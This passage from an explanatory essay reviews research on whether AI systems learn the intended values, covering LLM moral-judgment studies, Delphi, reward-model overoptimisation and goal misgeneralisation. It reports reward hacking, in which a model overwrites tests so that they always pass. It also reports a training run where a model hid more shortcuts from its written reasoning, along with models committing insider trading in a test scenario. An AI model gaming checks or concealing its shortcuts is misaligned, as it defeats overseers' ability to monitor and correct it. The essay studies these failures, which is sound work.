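The polite note about the failed exam is as cruel as an insult but worded differently. Schröder and colleagues' rewritten scenarios instead keep the wording of a bad act and remove what made it bad. "Unethical" and "worded like an unethical act" agree on the original scenarios but differ on the rewritten ones. GPT-4o-mini's ratings became much milder when rats replaced cats, and they changed more than people's ratings did when notes replaced exam answers. These results suggest that Schröder and colleagues go too far in concluding that language models generalise to similar strings of words, not to similar meanings.

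### Whether the rewritten scenarios were fair

Dillion, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can Better Capture Human Judgments*, object that many of the rewritten scenarios make little sense. In one, a person rescues a tree from an injured kitten, and in another, someone closes a lift door on an elderly mosquito. If people don't know what a scenario means, a model's failure to match their average rating of it is little evidence against the model.

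Schröder's figures give this objection some support. People's ratings varied more on the rewritten scenarios, with an average standard deviation of about 2.2 points, compared with 1.6 on the originals. People also gave a positive rating, 1.76, to helping a man in a wheelchair *into* a busy intersection, perhaps because many of them read it as helping him across. But GPT-4o-mini misjudged running a marathon to win and campaigning to free the guilty, neither of which is absurd. The instructions also told both people and models that strange wording was not an error.

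Dillion and colleagues ran their own test with 727 people and 144 scenarios. Half the scenarios were old, and half were new versions that changed something morally important, such as how much harm an act caused or whether the agent intended it. They also asked people how confusing these scenarios and Schröder's were. The models, which included a version of GPT-5, agreed more closely with people on scenarios that people found clear. The models could also predict which scenarios would confuse people, but they were poor at estimating how far their own ratings were from people's.

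The newest model in that test dates from August 2025, and no retest seems to cover the strongest models of late 2026. Larger models are generally less sensitive to small changes in wording, so the current ones probably no longer condemn shaving an elder. The experiment is still useful for what it shows about the method, because a developer who had tested GPT-4o-mini only on the original scenarios would have seen a correlation of 0.99 and had no warning of the other results.

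A model's answers to moral questions can also depend on how the prompt is worded. *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (2026) repeats an earlier test that asked OpenAI models whether to pull the lever in the trolley problem, where diverting a runaway trolley kills one person instead of several. It compares four versions of the prompt, including one that swapped "Yes or No" for "No or Yes" and another that described the dilemma instead of assuming that the model knew it. The wording shifted the models' answers by 69 to 100 percentage points, so a single prompt could have given almost any impression of what the models favoured.

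A model's own ratings also understate how much people disagree, because its answers to a repeated question vary far less than different people's answers. Dillion and colleagues estimated the spread of human ratings more accurately by asking the model what share of people would choose each rating. The model therefore had information about human disagreement that its own ratings did not reflect. Similarly, offenders taking the moral/conventional task could predict what most people condemn without giving their own opinion.

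### The same verdict with different motives

People who agree about an act can still disagree about why someone did it. Wu and Dreher (2026), in *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models*, looked for such disagreement using a story about two doctors. Dr Schmitt bills a health insurer for services that patients never received. Dr Bauer finds out and either stays silent or reports it to the hospital's compliance department, a regulator or a national newspaper.

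In an earlier study, 125 people in one group and 742 in another each read one version of the story. They rated Dr Bauer's moral character on a six-point scale, along with four possible motives: a sense of duty, a wish to help others, self-interest, and a wish to harm a colleague. For each version and group, Wu and Dreher collected 200 sets of ratings from each of five models, telling the model each time to answer as a person of a certain age and gender. The table shows how much the average ratings changed when Dr Bauer reported the fraud instead of staying silent. The human figures come from the smaller group.

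| | People | DeepSeek-V3 | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Llama 3.1 8B | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wish to help | −0.01 | +1.74 | +2.60 | +2.15 | +0.65 | +3.52 |
| Wish to harm | +0.66 | −0.20 | −0.15 | +0.49 | +0.26 | −0.38 |
| Self-interest | −0.80 | −1.06 | −0.73 | −2.76 | −0.31 | −3.07 |
| Duty | +2.55 | +1.74 | +3.62 | +4.95 | +0.62 | +3.93 |
| Moral character | +1.23 | +1.12 | +2.27 | +2.21 | +0.62 | +2.61 |

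Both people and the models rated Dr Bauer more favorably for reporting the fraud than for staying silent, and both gave higher ratings for duty. People's ratings of the doctor's wish to help others were no higher when the doctor reported the fraud, but the models' ratings rose by 0.65 to 3.52 points. People also gave higher ratings for hostility when the doctor reported it, while most of the models did not.

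Correlations hid some of these differences, as they had in Grizzard's study. Across the four versions of the story, each model's average character ratings correlated with the smaller group's at 0.90 or more. Llama's correlation was 0.92, yet its average ratings for silence and going to the newspaper were almost identical, at 4.09 and 4.08.

The motives also had different weight for people and models. Among people, each extra point of perceived hostility was associated with a character rating 0.13 to 0.15 points lower, after allowing for the other motives and the version of the story. In most of the models, the corresponding change was between 0.07 points lower and 0.01 higher. A model might therefore be too generous to someone who reports a rival out of spite, but this is a guess, because Wu and Dreher didn't test a story that states such a motive. The error would resemble the case of the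 two reward functions that gave a joke the same average for opposite reasons, then diverged when the audience changed.

Wu and Dreher note that they used a single story and five models, and did not register their analyses in advance. People and models rated motives and character together, so the results can't show that either worked out the motive first and then judged the character. Many of the models' ratings were at the top of the scale, which can distort the links between them. The larger group of people rated Dr Bauer 0.34 points lower on duty than the smaller group did, and no model reproduced this difference. But the larger group was older, was recruited differently and read that the events had happened some time ago, so it is unclear which of these mattered.

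Dr Bauer is also fictional, and the story doesn't reveal the true motive. The models' interpretation differs from people's, but it isn't wrong in the way that a rating of −3.9 for running a marathon is. The difference may still be serious for a developer who wants a system to judge as people do.

### Delphi

The general-purpose models in these studies learned about morality mostly as a by-product of learning to predict text. Researchers at the Allen Institute for AI trained another system, Delphi, specifically on moral judgments, and in October 2021 they put it online, where anyone could ask it about an act. The Japan Times (2021) reported that when the psychologist Joseph Austerweil asked whether to kill one person to save 100 others, Delphi answered yes, but when he changed the number to 101, it answered no.

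*Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) describes Delphi, a language model with 11 billion parameters trained on 1.7 million judgments about everyday situations. The judgments were combined from four existing datasets and came mostly from educated white Americans. Delphi classifies an act as good, bad or a matter of personal discretion, and adds a short phrase such as "it's rude". It is meant to predict what people like those who gave the judgments would say, and Jiang and colleagues don't endorse the judgments as correct.

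The idea comes from the American philosopher John Rawls, who proposed in 1951 that we could discover the principles behind people's moral judgments by collecting their verdicts on many cases and looking for patterns. Rawls later decided that this was not enough, because people can share a prejudice. He thought we should sometimes use principles of justice to correct the verdicts, and sometimes the reverse.

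Delphi matched the human label on 92.8% of examples outside its training data, compared with 79.5% for GPT-4. Some of this lead probably came from training on the dataset's style of labelling, since the older GPT-3 improved from 60.2% to 82.8% when it was first given some labelled examples. But Delphi's verdicts depended on more than the presence of bad words. It rated killing a bear wrong, killing a bear to save a child okay, and killing a bear to please a child wrong. Jiang and colleagues wrote 259 situations that added details to simple acts in this way, and Delphi's verdicts always shifted in the same direction as people's.

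Delphi failed in several ways. For example, it misjudged "performing genocide if it creates jobs", which few people would find difficult to judge. Its training data covered friendships, work and family life, but contained little about weighing mass murder against economic benefits. Testing its accuracy on unseen examples from the same collection could not reveal this failure, as in the story of the tank detector.

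Delphi also classified eating with the left hand in India as normal, though many people there find it offensive. Whether this is a mistake depends on the intended concept. The answer is wrong as a guide to manners in India, but American annotators might well have given the same one.

The researchers then tested Delphi on 8,094 statements that a particular group has a human right, such as "poor people have the right to own property". Its answers disagreed with 1.3% of them overall, and with about 6% of those about groups defined by wealth or class. When the researchers inserted "should", making the statements about what rights people ought to have, the overall figure fell to 0.2%. Delphi may have treated some of the original statements as descriptions of how the world treats poor people. If so, part of the apparent prejudice came from confusing a factual question with a normative one, though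 the researchers also think Delphi learned real biases from its data.

The researchers tried two remedies. First, they had annotators correct Delphi's answers to about 78,000 questions from website visitors, and added the corrected answers to the training data. Disagreement with the original rights statements fell from 1.3% to 0.7%. Second, they combined Delphi with ten moral rules from the philosopher Bernard Gert, such as "do not kill". For "mass genocide for greater good", the combined system collects verdicts on the whole act, on paraphrases of it, and on parts such as "mass genocide" and "achieve a greater good". It then finds the answer that leaves the fewest conflicts among these verdicts and the rules, and its answer is that the act is bad. The combined system was 3.7% more accurate on difficult questions from the website and 2% less accurate on the original collection.

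Jiang and colleagues conclude that a moral system needs both examples and principles, and that Delphi is not ready to guide people's decisions. Adding principles still requires judgment, because someone has to choose them, and a rule like "do not kill" has to give way when a bear is attacking a child.

### Knowing what people value and acting on it

Most tests of models' moral abilities resemble the ones above. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 and concluded that researchers had mainly checked whether models match people's verdicts on carefully chosen scenarios. In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues instead propose testing five dimensions of moral competence separately. A model that passed every such test might still not act on its answers, and people disagree about how much those answers would be worth if it didn't.

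In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Matthew Barnett (2023) argued that GPT-4 should make people less worried about AI. He was responding to Eliezer Yudkowsky and others at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), who had long argued that human values are too complicated to write down safely. In one of Yudkowsky's examples, someone wishes for their mother to be far from the centre of a burning building, and a genie grants the wish by throwing her out of it.

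Barnett separated three things that a developer might want:

- an AI that understands human values
- a usable function that can tell people how good any outcome is
- an AI that cares about bringing good outcomes about

Barnett agreed that MIRI had always expected advanced AIs to understand human values, and that GPT-4 might not care about those values. But he argued that people can use GPT-4's understanding. An AI could understand human values and still lie about them or stay silent, whereas people can ask GPT-4 whether an outcome is good and usually get a sensible answer. He expected later models to do this about as well as an ordinary person. Developers could then use the answers as another system's objective. Since MIRI had presented this step as difficult, he thought its staff should become more optimistic.

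Yudkowsky replied in the comments on Barnett's post that he had never expected a superintelligence to have trouble predicting which outcomes people would approve of. He said the hard part was getting values into an AI's preferences, and that complicated values made this harder and more dangerous. He compared progress in prediction to making smoother ball bearings for a perpetual motion machine. Such a machine might need good bearings, but the lack of them was never the main obstacle to building one. Barnett answered that he hadn't made the claim Yudkowsky was attacking.

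Another commenter restated the disagreement in terms Barnett accepted. Human values may be complicated, but the instruction "ask GPT what is good" is short, so a developer no longer has to specify much. A critic replied that "dial a random phone number and ask" is just as short, and that nobody thinks it solves the problem. Others found the comparison unfair because a stranger on the phone would be slow and know nothing about the decision, while a language model could be part of the system and have access to all of the system's information.

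Barnett is right that a source of moral verdicts anyone can query is an advance. If one had existed in 2006, the dispute with Hibbard about smiley faces would have gone differently. How good the verdicts are is an empirical question. GPT-4o-mini's answers would not have been an adequate objective for a system that organised marathons. Newer models would do better, but an objective also has to be reliable on outcomes nobody has rated, including those a powerful system would find by searching for high scores.

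A better model of the world may not lead training to select the intended objective because, as one commenter pointed out, it makes every goal easier to specify. Suppose a learner favours short descriptions, as in Byrnes's count of programs, and that "what is good for people" takes 100 bits to describe and "what the raters will approve" takes 90. The learner then assigns 1,024 times as much probability to the raters' approval being the goal. If it learns more about people, the descriptions might shrink to 20 and 10 bits, but the ratio would still be 1,024. Better understanding therefore helps only if it shortens the description of the intended goal more than the descriptions of rival goals. Nobody in the discussion had measurements of this for real models.

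Developers make reward models out of language models, so a reward model should start with everything the language model has learned about human values, including the concept of cruelty. But training rewards it for using whatever best predicts the annotators' choices. If insulting words predict those choices as well as cruelty does, the reward model may have a good representation of cruelty that makes little difference to its scores.

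Yudkowsky's distinction is hard to apply to existing systems. Several commenters asked how anyone could know that GPT-4 predicts human preferences without sharing them, and what evidence would settle the question. One suggested that current models do care about people's preferences, but not robustly. On this view, a model that cared robustly would keep acting on those preferences in unfamiliar situations and when users tried to talk it out of them, and it wouldn't also care about things that conflict with them.

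Researchers can study this by observing what models do instead of asking for their opinions. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) uses a published scenario in which a model can commit insider trading, and varies the names, formatting and phrasing while keeping the situation the same. Results for Mistral Small 3.2, a 24-billion-parameter model, differed by 71 percentage points between versions. Among the four models that engaged in insider trading, rephrasing the sentences had a strong effect, while changing the name of the traded stock had a fairly weak one. Whatever these models had learned about insider trading didn't reliably control their conduct.

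Other models committed no violations in any version. They may have a stable disposition against insider trading, or their developers may have trained them to recognise this well-known test. Every version kept the structure of the original scenario, so the results fit both explanations. Distinguishing between them would require a new scenario that tempts models to cheat but doesn't resemble the published one.

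## What optimisation does to a close match

So far, the filter for cruel remarks has only sorted remarks that other people wrote. Suppose the website's operators also start a chatbot that replies to people who post there. For each reply, a language model writes several drafts, a scorer rates how kind each draft is, and the chatbot posts the highest-rated one. The operators trained the scorer on human labels, and it misjudges only one draft in 1,000. The misjudged drafts are polite humiliations like the note about the failed exam, and the scorer rates them above all the others.

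If the scorer only had to sort 1,000 drafts into kind and unkind, it would make about one mistake. It does much worse as the chatbot's goal, because the chatbot posts a humiliation whenever there is one among the drafts. Each draft has a 0.001 chance of being a humiliation, so the chance that at least one of *n* drafts is one is 1 − 0.999ⁿ, which is about 1% for 10 drafts and 63% for 1,000.

More drafts also help, because the best of many ordinary drafts is usually better than the best of a few. Suppose the quality of ordinary drafts follows a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the scorer ranks these drafts perfectly, and a humiliation has a quality of −10.

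| Number of drafts | Chance of posting a humiliation | Average quality of the posted reply |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | −0.01 |
| 10 | 1.0% | 1.42 |
| 100 | 9.5% | 1.32 |
| 1,000 | 63.2% | −5.13 |
| 10,000 | 99.995% | −10.00 |

The best number of drafts in this example is about 35, which gives an average quality of about 1.7. Operators who see only the ratings can't find this number, because the average rating of the posted replies keeps rising as the chatbot considers more drafts.

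A less accurate scorer can be a safer goal. Suppose a scorer gives half of all kind drafts a low rating, at random, but never gives a humiliating one a high rating. It would be useless as a filter because it makes so many mistakes, but a chatbot that considered 10 kind drafts would find at least one with a high rating 99.9% of the time. Underrated drafts do little harm because the chatbot needs only one good draft, whereas it may well post an overrated one.

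### Long answers and informative answers

Effects like this are known as *Goodhart's law*. *Embedded Agency* (2019) traces the name to the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse when people use them for control. In 2018 David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant sorted these effects into four types, which *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarises. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) uses the length of a chatbot's answers to illustrate two of these types that are easy to confuse.

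In *extremal Goodhart*, optimisation pushes a system into a range where the proxy and the goal are no longer correlated. For example, longer answers may be better within the range of lengths annotators saw. A reward model can then learn that longer is always better, and a chatbot trained on its scores will write far more than anyone wants to read. Gao and colleagues had seen this in other experiments.

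In *causal Goodhart*, the proxy is correlated with the goal, but changing the proxy doesn't change the goal. For example, annotators may have preferred longer answers only because they contained more information. A chatbot that pads its answers then raises its score without making them more informative.

Developers can prevent the runaway answers by keeping the chatbot to the lengths found in the training data. This doesn't prevent padding, because a two-sentence answer can be padded and still be an ordinary length. To detect padding, they could pad some answers at random and ask people whether the answers had improved.

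Random noise in the scores is a milder problem. Suppose a draft's score is its true quality *X* plus independent noise *Z*, and both follow bell curves. Among drafts with a given score, the expected quality is then

average quality + (score − average score) × Var(*X*) / (Var(*X*) + Var(*Z*)),

where Var is the variance, a measure of spread. If *X* and *Z* have equal variances, a draft that scores 4 points above average is on average only 2 points better than a typical draft. The operators will be disappointed, but picking higher-scoring drafts still helps.

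Gao and colleagues point out that noise of this kind can't explain why true quality eventually falls. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that the effect of optimising a measure depends on how often it differs very greatly from the goal. If the distribution of these differences has a long tail, optimising the measure can produce worse results on the goal. The chatbot's scorer causes harm because it is badly wrong about a few drafts, even though it ranks all the others perfectly.

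### Low error and low regret

A system's *regret* is the difference in true value between the best option it had and the one it chose. Developers can measure a reward model's average error on data like its training data. Fluri and colleagues (2024), in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, prove that if the training data give every option some probability, a low enough such error guarantees low regret. But for any error above zero, however small, there are training distributions for which a reward model with that error can lead to high regret.

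A simple case shows how both results can be true. Let ε be the average size of the reward model's errors, and let *p* be the frequency of the rarest option in the training data. Suppose the system chooses option *a* although *b* is better. Both options have a frequency of at least *p*, so the errors on *a* and *b* can add up to at most ε/*p*. If they were any larger, these two options alone would push the average error above ε. The reward model scored *a* at least as high as *b*, so *b*'s true advantage can't be greater than the two errors combined. Therefore

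regret ≤ ε / *p*.

Suppose replies have true values from 0 to 1 and the reward model's average error is 0.0001. If the rarest kind of reply makes up one in 1,000 of the training examples, the regret is at most 0.1. If it makes up one in a million, the limit is 100, which is uninformative because regret can't exceed 1. The reward model could score a worthless reply of that kind above the best one and still have an average error of about 0.000001.

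In the simple case, the guarantee depends on the rarest option, and language offers far more possible replies than any training set can contain. Developers often penalise a system for moving far from its original behaviour, which keeps it closer to familiar options. Fluri and colleagues prove that similar problems can remain even with this penalty.

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, prove a related result about choosing among a language model's answers. The limit depends on how often the original model gives the answers one would want. Let ε² now be the average squared error over the original model's answers. Let *C* measure how much more often a better system would give its preferred answers than the original model does. Whatever method a developer uses to choose answers, there are cases in which it falls short of the better system by at least

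¼ × √(*C* × ε²).

For example, if the better system always gives an answer that the original model gives once in 400 attempts, *C* is 400. If the typical error is 0.01, the shortfall can then be 0.05, which is five times as large.

Huang and colleagues also prove that picking the highest-scoring of *n* answers gets worse once *n* is large enough. In their tests on school mathematics problems, where the correct answers are known, accuracy rose at first and then fell as *n* grew. Accuracy did not fall with a more cautious selection method they designed.

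### How far true quality rises before it falls

Having people judge enough answers to trace the whole rise and fall would be expensive, so Gao and colleagues used a large "gold" reward model instead and treated its scores as the truth. They labelled 100,000 comparisons with it and trained smaller reward models on most of these labels. They then optimised language models against the smaller reward models and scored the results with the gold model.

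To measure how far optimisation had changed a language model, they used the *KL divergence*, which compares the probabilities of its answers before and after. For picking the best of *n* answers, it equals log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, where log is the natural logarithm. Let *d* be the square root of the KL divergence, and let *R*(*d*) be the average gold score, counted from 0 at the start. The results fitted two formulas:

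- for picking the best of *n*, *R*(*d*) = *d*(α − β*d*)
- for reinforcement learning, *R*(*d*) = *d*(α − β log *d*)

α reflects how quickly the gold score rises at first, and β how quickly that rise slows and then reverses with further optimisation. Both depend on the method and the reward model. If α is 1 and β is 0.2, for example, the formula for picking the best of *n* answers peaks at *d* = 2.5, which takes about 1,400 answers. The gold score would return to its starting level at *d* = 5, which would take about 200 billion. Reinforcement learning can move a model much further, because each step starts from the result of the one before.

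Gao and colleagues fitted the first formula to results for up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. Larger reward models and more labels gave better gold scores. The experiments used models from the GPT-3 family, so the values of α and β are now mainly of historical interest.

The gold model also leaves out a problem that real annotators would cause. If people choose answers that merely look right, a model trained on their choices has the same fault. Gao and colleagues mention a robot hand that learned from human feedback to *appear* to grasp a ball. In an experiment that treats such feedback as the truth, this would count as a success, just as the labels in the vault example would favour the human simulator.

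Removing the reward model does not alone solve the problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) studies methods that train a language model directly on people's preferences. The formula for reinforcement learning also fitted these methods when GPT-4's judgments were used as the measure of true quality.

The newest measurements concern the amount of human feedback. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, argue that the greatest possible improvement grows roughly in proportion to

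√min(log *M*, *K*),

where *M* is the number of comparisons and *K* is the KL divergence the developer allows. The reason is that the best of *n* random draws from a bell curve is at most √(2 log *n*) standard deviations above average. For 1,000 draws this limit is 3.7, and the actual average is 3.2. Allowing a larger *K* lets the system select more strictly, but the comparisons contain only enough information to select well from a limited number of answers.

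Aouad and colleagues tested this with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion. They trained the reward models on 600 to 300,000 comparisons and used them to choose among up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts. When the labels contained no random errors, the formula explained 97 to 99% of the variation in the best gold score. For the smallest reward model, a formula with log *M* in place of its square root fitted almost as well.

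More feedback therefore helps, but with diminishing returns. If the improvement were exactly proportional to √log *M*, a developer would need a trillion comparisons to double the improvement from 1,000. Unlike ordinary developers, Aouad and colleagues could use the gold score to find the number of answers at which quality peaked. Their theory also assumes that the quality of answers follows a bell curve, so it doesn't cover cases like the chatbot's rare and terrible drafts.

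*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) makes the much more pessimistic assumption that nearly all the outcomes a powerful system could bring about are far worse than the present state of the world. A humanoid robot that moves at random will fall over and do little damage, but a superintelligent robot that maximises a random score might rearrange the whole world, almost certainly for the worse. The paper proves that under such conditions, a very capable system pursuing a fixed score for outcomes tends to cause a catastrophe unless its designers have supplied an impractical amount of information about what they want. If the system's capability is limited to the right degree, pursuing the same score produces valuable results, just as the chatbot did best with about 35 drafts.

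The theorem assumes a system that knows its environment and maximises its score exactly. Existing systems don't do this, and developers can change a score when they notice a problem. The theorem is therefore better evidence about where ever-stronger optimisation of a fixed score would lead than about any current product.

### Training on written reasoning

Optimisation can also break a useful correlation without producing anything extreme. Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of cheating. In an example from *Reward Function Design*, a model that has to write code that passes certain tests gets a high score by replacing the tests with an instruction that always reports success. A model that plans such a shortcut often mentions it in its reasoning, so a mention of the shortcut is good evidence that the model took it.

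Training can weaken this evidence if the model's score depends partly on its written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) quotes an estimate of the effect from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026). Over a small training run of this kind that Google analysed, the model came to use words associated with shortcuts 61% less often. But signs of shortcuts in its solutions rose by 26%, and the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

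If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, every 100 at the start became 126 by the end, and the number the model didn't mention rose from about 11 to about 46. A developer who counted only the shortcuts the model mentioned would have thought it was taking fewer.

In a comparable run where the score no longer depended on the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which suggests that training on the reasoning caused the fall. The evidence comes from a small run that was not part of any released model, so the effect could be larger or smaller elsewhere.

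When training began, whether the model mentioned a shortcut matched fairly well with whether it took one. But training that discouraged these mentions could change what the model wrote without changing what it did, so its writing became weaker evidence of whether it was taking shortcuts.

### When a substitute is good enough

Despite these failures, a score can be safe as a goal without meaning the same as the intended concept. Suppose the chatbot can choose only from 200 stock replies, and the operators sort all posts into 50 kinds of situation. The situation matters because "Congratulations!" is kind to someone who has passed an exam and may be cruel to someone who has failed. The operators can check the scorer's top-ranked reply for all 50 situations in an afternoon. If every one is a good reply, it doesn't matter whether the score measures kindness or something unrelated to it.

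More generally, let *A* be the set of options a system can reach. If a score ranks the options in *A* exactly as the intended concept does, the system will choose as well as it would have by using the concept itself. Disagreement about anything outside *A* has no effect on its choices. (If the options are gambles, the score must also agree about *how much* better one outcome is than another.)

This requirement is stronger than actual co-extension, because most of the options a system considers never happen, but it can be much weaker than necessary co-extension. A program that picks out zoo animals with hearts could look for kidneys instead, but a program that designs new animals could not, since it might design one with kidneys and no heart.

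It is hard to find out whether a score meets the requirement, because what belongs in *A* depends on the system's abilities as well as on the score. The chatbot's scorer is a tolerable goal with 10 drafts but a terrible one with 1,000. A chatbot that could also send private messages, or pay people to rate its replies, would have options that nobody had checked. Operators who give the chatbot a more capable language model or new tools therefore need to retest the scorer.

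If a learned score meant the same thing as the intended concept, developers wouldn't need to test whether the two match, just as someone who knows that "furze" and "gorse" mean the same doesn't need to compare any shrubs. Developers have no such guarantee, so they have to rely on tests and on whatever they know about how the system will search.

### When the concept has to cover something new

If two concepts agree on all reachable options, either will do as long as the question stays the same. Every equilateral triangle is equiangular and vice versa, so a program that sorts triangles could use either concept. But if its users then ask it to extend the same idea to four-sided figures, it matters which concept the program learned. A rhombus can have equal sides and unequal angles, and a rectangle can have equal angles and unequal sides. Testing the program on triangles could not have shown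 which concept it was using.

People often have to extend value-laden concepts to new situations, because they keep finding new ways of treating one another. A system may also need to restate its goal if its model of the world changes. In such cases, past correct choices among the old options don't settle what to do next, and it helps to know why people set the concept's boundaries where they did.

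Steven Byrnes argues in *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* that people underestimate how hard it will be for a machine to extend a concept like "human flourishing" to unfamiliar cases. When people consider whether an unfamiliar way of life is an example of human flourishing, they think about it from different angles and will probably say yes if it seems good to them. The phrase seems to extend easily to new cases because people supply the judgment themselves. A machine that has learned only which things people usually associate with the phrase can't consult the same reactions.

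Byrnes gives an example involving another such concept, *corrigibility*, roughly a machine's willingness to let people direct and correct it. Talking an unhappy religious fundamentalist out of their faith might fit some of what people associate with corrigibility and conflict with the rest. A person would think it over and come to some view, but a machine might form a preference almost at random or avoid the situation altogether.

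On this argument, the evaluation that a neutral substitute leaves out matters in practice. The chatbot didn't need any attitude towards cruelty to choose well from stock replies that people had checked. But if McDowell was right that shared reactions guide people in new cases, a system that neither has those reactions nor can predict them could match every past verdict and still misapply the concept to new cases.

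A commenter on Byrnes's post replies that language models such as Claude can already reason in detail about somewhat unfamiliar situations, using moral intuitions from their training. The commenter adds that human reactions alone are not a dependable guide. For most of history, people who saw slaves suffer every day felt little compassion for them, and it took cultural change and argument to alter this. A model can learn from the written record of those arguments.

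Byrnes had anticipated part of this reply, writing that strange science-fiction scenarios, like the molecular smiley faces, are not really new to models trained on internet text. But this doesn't answer the commenter's point about argument. If people extended their concern to slaves partly by reasoning from principles they already held, a system that reasons well from the same principles might be able to do something similar.

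Byrnes sees no easy way for developers to avoid both kinds of failure. If they keep training a system towards a score, its goals will also fit the score's errors. If they stop early to prevent this, the system will have to extend the concept using whatever it has learned by then.

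## Training changes that favour the intended concept

Developers can also try to influence which concept a system learns, so that its score has fewer errors for later training to exploit. Video games are convenient for testing such methods because a program can check exactly whether a player has reached the intended goal.

### Moving the coin

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained the CoinRun program that ran past the coin. Its skills carried over to the new levels, where it still jumped over obstacles and avoided enemies, but it pursued the wrong goal. They call this *goal misgeneralisation*. Moving the coin in just 2% of the training levels made a large difference, because running to the right in those levels gets no reward unless the coin is on the way.

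*Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeats the experiment with coins scattered over the last fifth of the level. Programs trained this way later collected coins anywhere in the level, including the first four fifths, where no coins had appeared during training.

Langosco's group trained a simulated mouse in a maze game where the cheese was always in the top right corner, and it learned to go to the corner rather than to the cheese. They then trained other mice with the cheese placed at random near the corner. These mice still relied partly on location unless the area where the cheese could appear was quite large.

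In another maze, the mouse had to reach a yellow line. When the researchers then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line, it went to the gem 89% of the time. Whether this was a mistake depends on whether they had wanted it to find lines or yellow things, and they had not needed to decide that for the training mazes.

Moving the coin in CoinRun produces agreement on a more varied set of training levels, and any agreement beyond those levels comes from the learner's inductive bias. Developers also have to know what to vary. They could fix CoinRun because they had noticed that the coin was always at the end of the level.

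### Searching for the levels that matter

In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) tried to make the training procedure find the important levels by itself. They built three maze games, each with an intended goal and a rival goal that usually led to the same behaviour. They varied the share of levels where the two goals led to different behaviour from one in 100,000 to one in ten.

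| Game | Intended goal | Rival goal | Levels that separate them | Share that ordinary training needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | Reach the cheese | Reach the top left corner | The cheese is somewhere else | About 10% |
| Cheese on a dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish | The cheese and the dish are apart | About 1% |
| Keys and chests | Open chests | Collect keys | 10 keys and 3 chests, instead of 3 keys and 10 chests | About 10% |

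Developers ordinarily train a system to raise its average score. Suppose each maze is scored from 0 to 1 and the cheese is outside the corner in one maze in 1,000. A mouse that always runs to the corner loses at most one point in that maze and nothing in the other 999, so its average is within 0.001 of the best possible. Training that stops within 0.001 of the best average may therefore produce this mouse. But if developers judge the mouse by its worst maze, its score can be a full point below the best possible.

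In *minimax regret* training, an adversary program looks for levels where the program being trained has the largest regret, meaning its shortfall from the best possible score. The program then trains on those levels. If its regret falls below some small number ε on every level, its average regret must also be below ε on any mixture of levels it meets later. A mouse that ignored the cheese could not meet this condition, however rare the mazes where ignoring the cheese lowers its score.

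The researchers tried two practical versions. One stores and replays the levels with the highest estimated regret, and the other also makes random changes to those levels. In the first game, every version learned the intended goal when only 1% of levels separated the goals, and some did so with far fewer. When given the exact best possible scores, the version that edits levels succeeded in all three games even when only one level in 100,000 separated the goals.

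Developers don't usually know the exact best possible score on a level, so the practical estimate used the highest score the program had ever achieved there. In the game with keys and chests, the program rarely got a high score by chance on the separating levels, so the estimates were too low and the program appeared to have already mastered those levels. With these estimates, the version that edits levels did worse than ordinary training.

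The theorem guarantees good choices on every level the game can generate, including levels nobody will ever play. It does not guarantee that the intended concept is preserved, because two different goals that lead to the same route in every possible maze would both meet the guarantee.

It also assumes a correct reward on every level the adversary picks. A program can check whether a mouse has reached the cheese, but an adversary searching for a cruelty filter's worst mistakes would find strange remarks that people would have to judge correctly. If they misjudged those remarks, the search would concentrate training on the judges' mistakes.

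### Asking where the rules disagree

Another approach is to find several rules that fit the labels and ask people only about cases where the rules differ. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) gives a medical example of why this might help. In one collection of chest X-rays, many patients with a collapsed lung already had a thin drain in their chest to treat it. A program trained on these images can learn to detect the drain, and then do badly on untreated patients, who are the ones needing a diagnosis.

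The eight kinds of remark counted earlier illustrate how the questions work. Five kinds had labels, and four easily described rules each fitted all five. The table shows how each rule labels the other three.

| Rule | Insult not meant to hurt, to an acquaintance | Polite remark meant to hurt an acquaintance | Polite remark meant to hurt a close friend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remarks meant to hurt | Not cruel | Cruel | Cruel |
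| Insults meant to hurt | Not cruel | Not cruel | Not cruel |
| Insults, except harmless teasing between close friends | Cruel | Not cruel | Not cruel |
| Remarks meant to hurt, and all insults to people who aren't close friends | Cruel | Cruel | Cruel |

A thousand more labels for the five familiar kinds would not separate these rules. But if someone says that the note about the failed exam is cruel, only the first and last remain, and a question about a clumsy joke to an acquaintance decides between those two. The third column adds nothing, because all four rules treat it like the second. (A program that also considered the four stranger rules that fit would need all three answers.)

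Real programs don't come with a list of rules, so Lee and colleagues train one network with several outputs, called *heads*. Each head has to fit the labels. The heads also make predictions about unlabelled examples from the setting where people will use the program, and training pushes these predictions towards being statistically independent of one another.

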